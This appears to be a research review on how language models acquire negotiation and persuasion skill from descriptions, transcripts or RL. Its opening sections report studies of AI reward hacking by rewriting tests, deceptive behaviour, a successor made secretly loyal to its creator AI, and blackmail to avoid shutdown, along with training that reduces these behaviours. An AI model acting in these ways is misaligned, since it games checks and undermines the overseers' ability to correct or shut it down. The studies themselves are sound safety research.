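Realistic versions of assistant training removed most of the effect. Attempts to rewrite the test fell to about zero, and deceptive behaviour returned to normal except for a small remnant after one version of the training. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some too small to distinguish from chance. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the models on examples of helpful answers, which reduced reasoning about reward to a very low level, and then applied RL that rewarded hacking.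 All the models hacked more, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. So later training can hide a tendency that RL brings back. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they used up to 150 million tokens (pieces of text) on one subject, all at the end of pretraining.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put the documents into pretraining itself. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They removed most of that text for some models, and for others added articles, lectures and stories, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well or badly. They then tested the models on 4,174 two-option questions. In a typical question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make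 the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. They generated no matching documents for about a third of the questions. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Text about AI in training | Before assistant training: matched questions | Before: unmatched questions | After assistant training: matched questions | After: unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
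| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad conduct added only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the model had learned to behave badly. The 74% and the fall to 9% are much stronger evidence that the documents changed behaviour. Both effects carried over to questions without matching documents, and both survived assistant training in a weaker form. Oddly, the model that had read about bad conduct throughout pretraining ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a behaviour easier for later training to remove. Their assistant training used example answers and pairs of better and worse answers, and they did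 not test the outcome-based RL that large developers now use.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did follow the effect through RL. They wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario where the model is about to be shut down. They attribute the blackmail to the model treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually go. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, a text that sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In related runs, models trained on constitution documents kept their advantage through RL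 aimed at harmlessness.

Training on demonstrations of the right conduct had a surprisingly small effect by comparison. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turns down a similar temptation, and its average rate of misconduct across three such scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training text seems to shape a model's tendencies more effectively when it includes reasons for the behaviour.

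### Choosing an act and being able to perform it

These results don't show that descriptions teach a model to negotiate, because the behaviours tested are easy to carry out once chosen. A model can answer a two-option question with one letter, and refraining from blackmail takes no skill. Tice and colleagues say their "metrics reflect propensities rather than execution". Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 already knew how to do tasks such as answering in German, and that unfamiliar tasks would be a harder test.

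Rewriting the test in Hu and colleagues' coding problems takes only a few lines, and comments in the code described the flaw, but only about a third of the attempts succeeded. That fraction is uncertain because attempts were rare, but it shows that a description can make a model try something without making it good at it.

The sceptic is right about these experiments, but the inheritance view doesn't require descriptions to supply the skill. The model could speak German because its pretraining data contained enactment, in the form of German text. The description of Pangolin only determined when the model used German. A model might likewise learn to flatter from millions of conversations and learn from a handbook that flattery works on officials. On this account, the experiments confirm one half of the inheritance view, that descriptions can select a behaviour the model already has. They don't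 show whether transcripts have taught the model skills such as flattery.

Cook and colleagues come closest to showing that models can also learn a procedure from a description. They trained models on the source code of invented functions, without any examples of the functions running, and then asked for the output on particular inputs. This worked if the training also included other functions, shown both as code and in operation. With that training, a 14-billion-parameter model learned about as much from one piece of code as from 100 worked examples. The functions were random combinations of loops and arithmetic, so the model can't simply have known each one from pretraining. The trained model was still less reliable than a model with the code in its prompt.

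The order of training matters for RL. In one version, the models first read the code of all the functions and then practised running some of them. The practice also improved their performance on functions they had only read about. Pretraining followed by RL has the same order, so if the result carries over to conversation, a model that practises haggling might also get better at tactics it has read about but never tried.

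We have good reason to doubt that this finding about code carries over fully to social strategies. Cook and colleagues found that models learned procedures less well from descriptions in ordinary language, which is what handbooks contain, than from code, which specifies every step. A function also receives all its input at the start, while a negotiator keeps getting new information as the negotiation proceeds.

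### A described tactic against a live counterpart

The obvious next experiment would train a model on descriptions of a negotiating or persuasive tactic and test how well it uses the tactic on a counterpart who responds, but our search found no study that does this. The closest studies either train models on examples of tactics being used or measure something other than whether the model uses them successfully.

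*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) fine-tunes models on human negotiation turns from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. The models' mix of tactics moved closer to the human one, but a model can negotiate in a human style and still lose. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) trains models to name a persuasion tactic, such as an appeal to authority, when someone uses it on them. Recognising a tactic may help a model resist it, but using one is a different ability.

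In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) do use a counterpart that responds. One model asks for money on behalf of people in need, and another holds $100 and is told to keep it if it can. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 8,000 persuasion dialogues in which the assistant is always the persuader. The most striking change came when this model held the money, since it gave away 84% of it, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. The dialogues contain almost no examples of saying no, and training on them weakened the model's tendency to refuse, which it needs when it holds the money. Its chance of conceding something on the first turn rose from 14% to 71%.

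The researchers also trained a small model to imitate stronger ones in each role. As the asker, its share of the money rose from 44% to 68%, though the true gain could plausibly be between 9 and 40 percentage points. This is some evidence that training a model to imitate persuasion improves its live persuasion. But the trained asker got only 2% from a holder that had learned to refuse. Across the 15-model tournament, the holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands and the asker's explained 2%, so the game is a poor measure of how persuasive a model is.

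A direct test would need a tactic that no existing text shows in use. Researchers could fine-tune one model on several hundred paraphrased descriptions of the tactic and another on transcripts of it being used, and give a third the description in its prompt. All three would then bargain with the same responsive buyers. Most importantly, researchers would measure how each model responds when a buyer reacts in a way the description didn't cover. If the first model opens with the tactic as often as the second but handles such reactions worse, the descriptions have taught it to try the tactic but not how to adapt it.

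## Why might live interaction need a skill that text does not teach?

The inheritance view is most plausible when the training text includes transcripts of real negotiations. Suppose a developer trained a model on a million transcripts of excellent negotiators until it could predict their lines almost perfectly. There are still reasons to doubt that it would negotiate as well as they did. The oldest reason comes from robotics, where engineers often train machines to copy recorded human behaviour, a method called imitation learning.

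### Slips and what follows them

A good driver provides thousands of examples of how to steer in the middle of a lane and hardly any of how to get back from the verge. A model that copies her will sooner or later drift towards the verge. There it has nothing to copy, so it is likely to make further errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $e$ be the model's average error rate per move, measured in situations that the human expert gets into, and let $T$ be the number of moves. If a move can cost at most 1, then

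$$C(\text{model}) \le C(\text{expert}) + T^2 e$$

where $C$ is the expected total cost.

A negotiating model with an error rate of 1% has a $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, chance of slipping at least once in 20 turns if its errors are spread evenly. If it loses every turn from the first slip onwards, the expected loss is about 2 turns. The bound on the expected loss is $20^2 \times 0.01 = 4$ turns, which the model reaches if it makes all its errors in the opening message, because it then loses all 20 turns in 20% of dialogues. Over 100 turns, evenly spread errors lead to a slip in 63% of dialogues and an expected loss of about 37 turns. The bound is then 100 turns, which is uninformative because no dialogue can lose more than that.

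Practice can reduce the loss. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents a method called DAgger. The model acts, an expert records what she would have done in each situation the model reached, and the model trains on her answers before trying again. If the model's error rate in its *own* situations is $e$, the extra loss over $T$ turns is at most $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong move can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, our negotiator loses at most 0.2 turns over 20, and 1 turn over 100. DAgger would need an experienced colleague to read every awkward moment the model gets into and write the next line. Reinforcement learning also trains the model in situations its own actions create, but it doesn't need the colleague.

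Much therefore depends on $u$, which is often small in conversation because many mistakes can be repaired. A seller who misreads a joke can apologise, and a confused buyer will usually ask what she meant. But a seller who reveals the lowest price she would accept can't take it back, and an improper hint to the wrong official may end the attempt. For mistakes like these, $u$ is close to $T$, and the guarantee for practice is no better than the one for imitation.

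Transcripts also differ from the driver's recordings because the people in them often make mistakes. Forum threads and court records are full of misunderstandings, withdrawn offers and attempts to rescue a deal, so pretraining data includes many examples of people recovering from their mistakes. But a model may make mistakes that people seldom make, such as agreeing to two incompatible terms in successive messages.

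A more general reply comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They studied imitation with the logarithmic loss that pretraining uses. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the older analysis and theirs bound the shortfall in reward, up to constants, by

$$\frac{R\,T\log|\Pi|}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

respectively. Here $n$ is the number of recorded dialogues, $R$ the largest total reward, and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models that training chooses among. If the only reward is the final price, $R$ doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. Under the older bound, dialogues five times as long would need five times as many transcripts for the same guarantee, and under the newer one they need no more. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, letting an expert correct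 the model's own attempts can't improve on this, although they suggest that such corrections may help in practice, for example through better exploration.

This result seriously weakens the argument from compounding error, but it requires that at least one of the candidate models can reproduce the expert's behaviour. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that if none can, a model trained by next-token prediction gets worse as sequences get longer. The proof also assumes that the recordings include whatever the expert was reacting to, but a negotiator often reacts to something she knows and never mentions.

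### Treating one's own move as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a game to show what can go wrong when a model imitates an expert who knows something it doesn't. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so anyone watching her can infer its location from her choice. A model trained on recordings of her then has to play without being told where the prize is. It picks a box at random and, by the same inference, becomes certain that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

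Something similar could happen to a model that learned to sell cars from transcripts. Suppose half the buyers in the transcripts were rich, and the human sellers knew which ones. They opened with a high price to 90% of the rich buyers and 10% of the others, so a reader who sees a high opening price can be 90% sure the buyer is rich. The model then opens high with a stranger. It knew nothing about him when it chose that price, so the chance that he is rich is still 50%. He objects to the price, as 60% of rich buyers and 90% of the others would. That lowers the chance to 40%, and the model should probably lower its price. But if it treats its own opening price as evidence that the buyer is rich, as it would in a transcript, it puts the chance at 86% and keeps the price high.

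Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the move and $o$ the reply. The watcher's inference and the actor's are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the actor chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ belongs in the calculation only if the person who made the move knew the hidden fact. Data gathered by watching are called passive, and data gathered by making the moves oneself are called interventional.

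Ortega and colleagues tried both calculations on a gambling machine with five levers, where an imitator copied an expert who usually pulled the best one. The imitator settled on a wrong lever in two of three 20-round runs with the watcher's calculation, but found the best lever in all three with the actor's calculation. This is a toy demonstration, and they did not test whether language models make the same mistake in real conversations.

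They also say the problem hardly matters when the replies reveal a lot about the hidden fact, because the two calculations then nearly agree. A buyer who mentions his salary, for example, would soon correct the model. Chat formats also mark which messages are the model's own, so later training can teach it the difference. And in RL the model makes the opening offer itself, without knowing the buyer's wealth, so its training episodes no longer link high offers to rich buyers. But more transcripts wouldn't help, because the same hidden fact lies behind all of them. The problem is also greatest with people who reveal little, as an official who fears an audit is likely to do.

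### What else is missing from a transcript

A record of a conversation also does not show what the speakers were trying to do. Suppose the supplier's agent has heard that a colleague of the official lost his job over a failed contract, and she wants to find out whether the official fears the same. She asks him how things have been in his department, which reads like small talk. A model can learn from the record to ask that question at that point without learning what to listen for in the answer.

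A transcript also omits the moves the speaker considered and rejected. Other people may have tried those moves in other transcripts, but people choose their moves for reasons, which distorts the apparent success rates. Suppose threats work 60% of the time for people with real power over the other side and 5% of the time for everyone else, and powerful people make 90% of the recorded threats. Threats then succeed about 55% of the time in the transcripts. A model with no power that relies on this figure will overestimate its chance of success, which is only 5%. It could discover this by making threats, or by reasoning about who makes them and why.

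A pretrained model has some material for working out the reasons behind what people say. Novelists write down what their characters are thinking, retired diplomats explain why they held back, and negotiation teachers annotate cases line by line. Missing reasons are therefore a bigger problem for bribery, which skilled practitioners seldom write about, than for salary negotiations. Pretraining also gives the model some practice at inferring a speaker's aim from her previous lines, because doing so helps it predict her next one.

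### One reward for twenty messages

RL lets a model learn from the results of its own moves, but the training algorithm has to determine which moves produced the result, a problem called credit assignment. An outcome-based reward credits every message in an episode equally, so training makes a good question less likely if the negotiation failed and a blunder more likely if it succeeded.

These errors average out over many episodes, but it can take a lot of them. Suppose a particular question raises the final price by $d$ on average, while everything else in the conversation makes the price vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the effect to stand out from chance by two standard errors, one has to compare about

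$$n \approx \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

conversations that include the question with as many that don't. If the question is worth \$100 and the price varies by \$1,000, that is 800 of each. If someone could score the turn by itself, with a variation of only \$200, 32 of each would be enough. And if every turn adds its own independent variation, $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to the number of turns, and $n$ grows with it.

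A habit such as opening firmly comes up in every episode, so RL gets constant evidence about it. A good response to a rare situation is harder to learn. If only one official in fifty hints that he is afraid of being blamed, it takes 80,000 episodes to collect 1,600 conversations in which the question about blame makes sense. That is about six times as many episodes as in Tabacof and Joglekar's main runs. Credit assignment is therefore hardest for adapting to the particular person, the part of the skill that the model lacks according to the construction view.

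The reward may also fail to separate good endings from bad ones. If a buyer will pay at most \$500 and the seller can't go below \$600, the right result is no deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained models to bargain, including in such cases, and report that their reward did not distinguish a rational refusal from an irrational acceptance. They add that the counterpart's behaviour can change during training, so the model has to learn in a shifting environment.

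This argument is about how much training RL needs, though, not whether RL can build the skill. RL can adjust the weights without statistical proof about each message, and what it learns from one reassuring question can carry over to similar ones. It also needs less training if the starting model already asks about blame fairly often.

### How people learn to negotiate

*Learning Negotiations Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared several ways of teaching negotiation, including direct instruction, revealing information about the negotiation, drawing analogies and observation. The people who learned by observation improved the most but were the least able to state the principles that had helped them. Participants also wrote essays about the task, which predicted performance well among those who learned by analogy but poorly in the other groups.

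People can get better at negotiating without being able to say how, as Ryle would expect, and their written accounts are often a poor guide to how well they will do. Nadler and colleagues found no significant difference between direct instruction and any other method, including the best one, so their study doesn't show that explaining principles is useless.

The result for observation is a problem for both sides of the dispute about language models. It supports the distinction between skill and descriptive knowledge on which the construction view depends. But the observers learned the skill by watching others, and pretraining might teach it in a similar way through reading transcripts. The comparison is loose because human students come to a negotiation class with a lifetime of live conversation, and a pretrained model has had none. Observation may have shown the students how to apply a general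 ability to respond that they had already built through practice.

In *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, Van Boven and Thompson (2003) found more support for practice. They examined people's mental models of a negotiation, meaning how people think its parts fit together. Experience-based training was more likely than instruction to produce mental models like those of negotiators who had reached the best possible settlements. After ten weeks of this training, people's mental models were similar to those of successful novices but more abstract. This suggests that practice changes what people understand about a negotiation as well as how smoothly they carry it out. But a better understanding doesn't guarantee a better deal, so the finding is weaker evidence about skill than a difference in results would be.

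### Language models over many turns

The theoretical arguments mostly treat a model as an imitator of its training text, but a modern model can use the whole conversation to change course without any change to its weights. Ortega and colleagues accept that training over many tasks can produce this kind of adaptation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply. If these abilities were enough for live interaction, a model that can do a task from one complete instruction should also be able to do it when the same information arrives bit by bit.

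In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split the instructions for tasks such as writing a program or solving an arithmetic problem into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how quickly they melt. Scores were 39% lower on average than when the user gave the whole instruction at once. The following scores are for two of the models, averaged over four of the six tasks.

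| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The models did well when they got the pieces in a list, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. Repeating the information helped but didn't restore the original scores. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got worse much as the others did. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more unfounded assumptions.

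A better explanation for this pattern than compounding error seems to be that models answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then rely on their own wrong answers after the user has supplied the missing facts. Compounding error should get steadily worse as a conversation goes on. But when Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, the two models they tested already got lost with two, and finer splitting made little difference. Relying on earlier wrong answers resembles self-delusion, although the experiment can't show that it has the same cause.

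Laban and colleagues also ran each conversation ten times. The score at the 90th percentile, which they call aptitude, fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task over several turns, but not reliably. This favours the inheritance view, on which RL mainly has to add reliability.

The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the size of the drop may be out of date. The simulated users also wanted the model to succeed and eventually told it everything it needed. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse for this reason. Negotiation differs even more from their test, because the other side has reasons to withhold information.

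Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. They report that a method aimed at this gap substantially reduces the drop across a range of models. That would be encouraging for an assistant, since a user who has been misunderstood will normally help to correct the mistake. The supplier's agent can't count on such help, because the official may prefer to hide what he means, and working that out is a large part of the agent's job.

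## How often do models know the right move and fail to make it?

After the supplier's agent works out that the official is afraid of being blamed, it still has to use that knowledge well, for example by offering a guarantee in return for a longer contract. Researchers can study this step by telling a model what the other side wants, or checking that it already knows, and then recording what it does. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model identifies the right move and how often it makes that move.

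### Bargaining with the other side's priorities in hand

Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, negotiate the sale of a car. The contract covered the price and nine other terms, such as the delivery date, the trade-in value of the buyer's old car, the warranty and the colour. Before each negotiation, the researchers randomly set how much each term mattered to each side. They scored the final contract for each side from 0, the point at which that side would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

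In some negotiations, an "informed" agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to treat them as leverage, never concede them for free, and leave the other side just enough to accept. The table gives the average scores over 100 trials per condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
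| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which could be chance, but the information is very unlikely to have helped her. An informed buyer scored 0.016 higher than an uninformed one, a difference that could easily be chance.

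Cosentino and colleagues compare these results with an ideal agent that pushes the other side down to the least it could accept. That standard is harsh, because the other agent can make counteroffers, and the seller can't tell from a ranked list how much it will concede. But the informed seller didn't make even a small gain, which would have been enough to show that she could use the information.

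The agents had noticed what the other side wanted. A separate language model read their written reasoning and extracted each belief about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction. Accuracy among informed buyers passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation and rose more slowly among sellers. Informed agents had the list in front of them, so their accuracy isn't impressive in itself, but uninformed agents also did better than chance from the conversation alone.

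To see what the agents did with these beliefs, the researchers measured two things about each revised offer:

$$c = \sum_{f} \max(0,\; d_f\,\Delta_f) \qquad\qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

The concession $c$ is the total movement towards what the agent thinks the other side wants. $\Delta_f$ is the change in the offer on term $f$, and $d_f$ is $+1$ if the agent believes the other side wants more of that term and $-1$ if it believes they want less. The own gain $g$ is the agent's average movement in its own favour on the $K$ terms it cares about most, where $\theta_k$ is its weight on term $k$.

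Suppose a seller cares most about the price, the delivery date and the trade-in value, and knows that the buyer wants a lower price. If she cuts the price by a tenth of its range and asks for nothing in return, $c$ is 0.1 and $g$ is about −0.03. If she also lowers the trade-in value by three tenths of its range, $c$ is still 0.1 but $g$ rises to about +0.07, so both numbers are positive, as they are in a good trade.

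In the experiment, $g$ was usually near zero or negative on turns where an agent conceded something. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get less back for its concessions. A value near zero doesn't always indicate a mistake, because an even swap between two of the agent's own priorities also scores zero. But an agent that knows which terms matter only to the other side should be able to do better than even swaps.

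The final contracts show the same pattern. When the two sides preferred different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got the option he wanted in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't charge more for it. Their average price was within $1,000 of the average in deals where the buyer gave way.

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side named and was only weakly related to how much each side cared about price. If the agents had traded according to their priorities, a seller who cared mostly about money should have gotten a higher price than one who cared mostly about a late delivery date.

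Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade concessions. Before every offer, both agents had to fill in a template that named a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and the resulting package. Among informed agents, the contracts were no more efficient with the template. Their average distance from the nearest contract that neither side could improve without hurting the other was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. The failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, though this may be noise, since two runs of the same uninformed condition had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

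In one of these negotiations, the buyer offered to concede on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied that she would include the accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each package makes sense alone, but the seller's demand cancels the buyer's. Both sides had to use the template, so the experiment can't show whether it would help one side against an opponent who didn't use it.

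The seller's failure also appeared in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another company. Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. The template again brought no clear improvement. Buyers differed more between the two models. Qwen's buyers tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted, while DeepSeek's tended to offer it. Both models date from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

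### The same gap with nobody to bargain with

A model can fail to act on what it knows even when no people are involved. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a bandit task. The player has 50 presses to earn as many points as possible from ten buttons with different, unknown average payouts. Pressing the best button so far earns points now, but another button might be better.

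A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the worked examples that the researchers wrote for training, the score is

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average payout of button $a$ so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it. A button that has averaged 0.6 over 16 presses scores 0.85. One that has averaged 0.5 over four presses scores 1.0, so the rule picks it, because the player knows less about it. An untried button has an infinite score, which means that the rule tries every button before repeating any.

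Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. Even in those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (Other passages in the paper give 89% for correct reasoning and 64% for these familiar choices.)

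Those familiar choices reflect a single habit, in which the model worked out that it should try a new button and then didn't. The researchers could record this error only while at least one button remained untried, because once the player has tried them all, the best familiar button is the one with the highest score. When the researchers made the model press each button once at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB rule.

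They then applied RL to the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and both earned more. In the smaller one, the share of buttons tried fell at first but ended 12 percentage points higher after 30,000 updates, or roughly 77,000 games. A one-point bonus for pressing an untried button had a larger effect, raising the share from about 50% to 70%. This fits the earlier argument about credit assignment. Payouts spread over 50 presses are a poor signal that exploring was a good idea, whereas the bonus rewards exploring directly.

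Schmied and colleagues conclude that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured how well actions matched reasoning in the 27-billion-parameter model, but trained the smaller models. The results they report after training are about earnings and exploration.

On this task, a small model trained to imitate 32,000 games played by the UCB rule performed about as well as the rule itself. The rule bases every choice on payouts that the model can also see, so the model isn't misled by hidden facts, as someone copying a negotiator can be. RL also helped in noughts and crosses, where an opponent does respond. Against random play, the small model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing on average. The prompt listed the legal moves, and without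 that list the model reached only 0.45 against random play.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, propose a way to tell whether a model made a bad move because it lacked information or because it failed to use information it had. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated what information the model had about its position from its internal activity, and which positions it preferred from its choices. They then split the value lost by a move into $R + I$, where $R$ is the shortfall from the best move available given what the model knew, and $I$ is the value that knowing the exact situation would add. Over 3,194 decisions, $R$ fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, while $I$ rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped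 the model act on its information without improving that information. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The split is rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new situations even after reasoning.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

Written tests of social knowledge show a similar gap. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important. In one, a can of crisps in a supermarket has mould in it. Mary picks up the can and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

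Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, write the gap as

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{acc}(\text{explicit}) - \text{acc}(\text{applied})$$

where acc is the share of correct answers. Explicit questions ask what someone knows, believes or feels. Applied questions ask the model to use that to predict or judge the person's behaviour. The table gives the accuracies that Gu and colleagues report for some of their 21 models, with the gap this formula implies in percentage points.

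| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 28 |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% | 24 |

Random guessing would score 50% on every question. GPT-4o scored only 15.3%, which means it consistently blames Mary for something that only the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep her distance, as if she could see the snake.

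Models often do better when reminded of what they know. Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about the character's awareness into the prompt before asking what she would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour, but reached only 42.2% on judgement. Like Ryle's chess player, a model may fail to think of the right point, which a reminder fixes, or fail to see how to apply it. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its accuracy on behaviour only to 62.8%.

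Saxena and colleagues ask whether models are unable to apply such knowledge or are able to but don't. They tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%. Brief training on a related question with its answer raised it to 37.1% alone and to 69.7% with the reminder. Showing the model answered examples raised its prediction accuracy to 66.0% but lowered the accuracy of its judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%.

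DynToM, a test about how people's mental states change over several scenes, gives the best evidence of a missing capacity. When Saxena and colleagues gave the three models correct tables of those states, the models still couldn't use them reliably and got only 42%, 22% and 15% of the questions right.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. Saxena and colleagues find a gap of 72 points for Llama-3.1-8B on the SimpleToM stories, whereas Gu and colleagues' figures for the same model imply 42. On another set of stories, the three models' gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 9 points. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three, did 7 points better on DynToM's applied questions than on its explicit ones. So a large gap on one test doesn't establish a general inability to use social knowledge. Saxena and colleagues don't settle whether the gap persists in the largest models. The newest model in the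 table, GPT-5, came out in August 2025.

"Applied" questions still don't require the model to interact with anyone. The story contains everything the model needs, the model chooses from a list of answers, and Mary never reacts to its choice. In Moore and colleagues' terms, the model is a spectator, and only something like their persuasion game would make it a participant. A low score on applied questions suggests that a model will struggle in live interaction, since a model that can't predict what an unaware person will do will have trouble steering that person, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it will succeed.

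### Are the models just too accommodating?

The car sellers may have been able to bargain but not inclined to. Developers train assistants to be helpful, and a helpful assistant that learns what a buyer wants will tend to provide it.

This explanation fits the sellers' behaviour well. They did act on what they knew about the buyer, and this raised the buyer's score by about 0.07 in both model families. Giving both sides information also made the contracts more efficient, reducing their distance from the best available ones from 0.084 to 0.053. One would expect this from agents looking for terms that suit everybody. Training can produce such a tendency, as it did in the model that Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned on persuasion dialogues.

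The instructions may be partly responsible. Cosentino and colleagues told every agent that making a deal was important, and from the sixteenth turn they told agents with a pending offer to converge. But they also warned agents against giving things away for nothing, and explicitly advised informed agents to maximise their own score. If the sellers lacked only the disposition, this advice should have helped more than it did.

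The buyers are harder to explain. Qwen's buyers and sellers were the same model with the same assistant training, yet the buyers tended to hold back. Perhaps that training makes a model treat selling as customer service, although DeepSeek's buyers were accommodating too. More importantly, an informed Qwen buyer knew the seller's priorities and was willing to withhold them, but still gained almost nothing, which suggests a lack of skill.

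Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found signs of both defects in negotiations over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, while four small OpenAI models, each negotiating against itself, reached median prices between $225,000 and $228,500. In three of the four models, sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price against their instructions, as an overly accommodating agent might.

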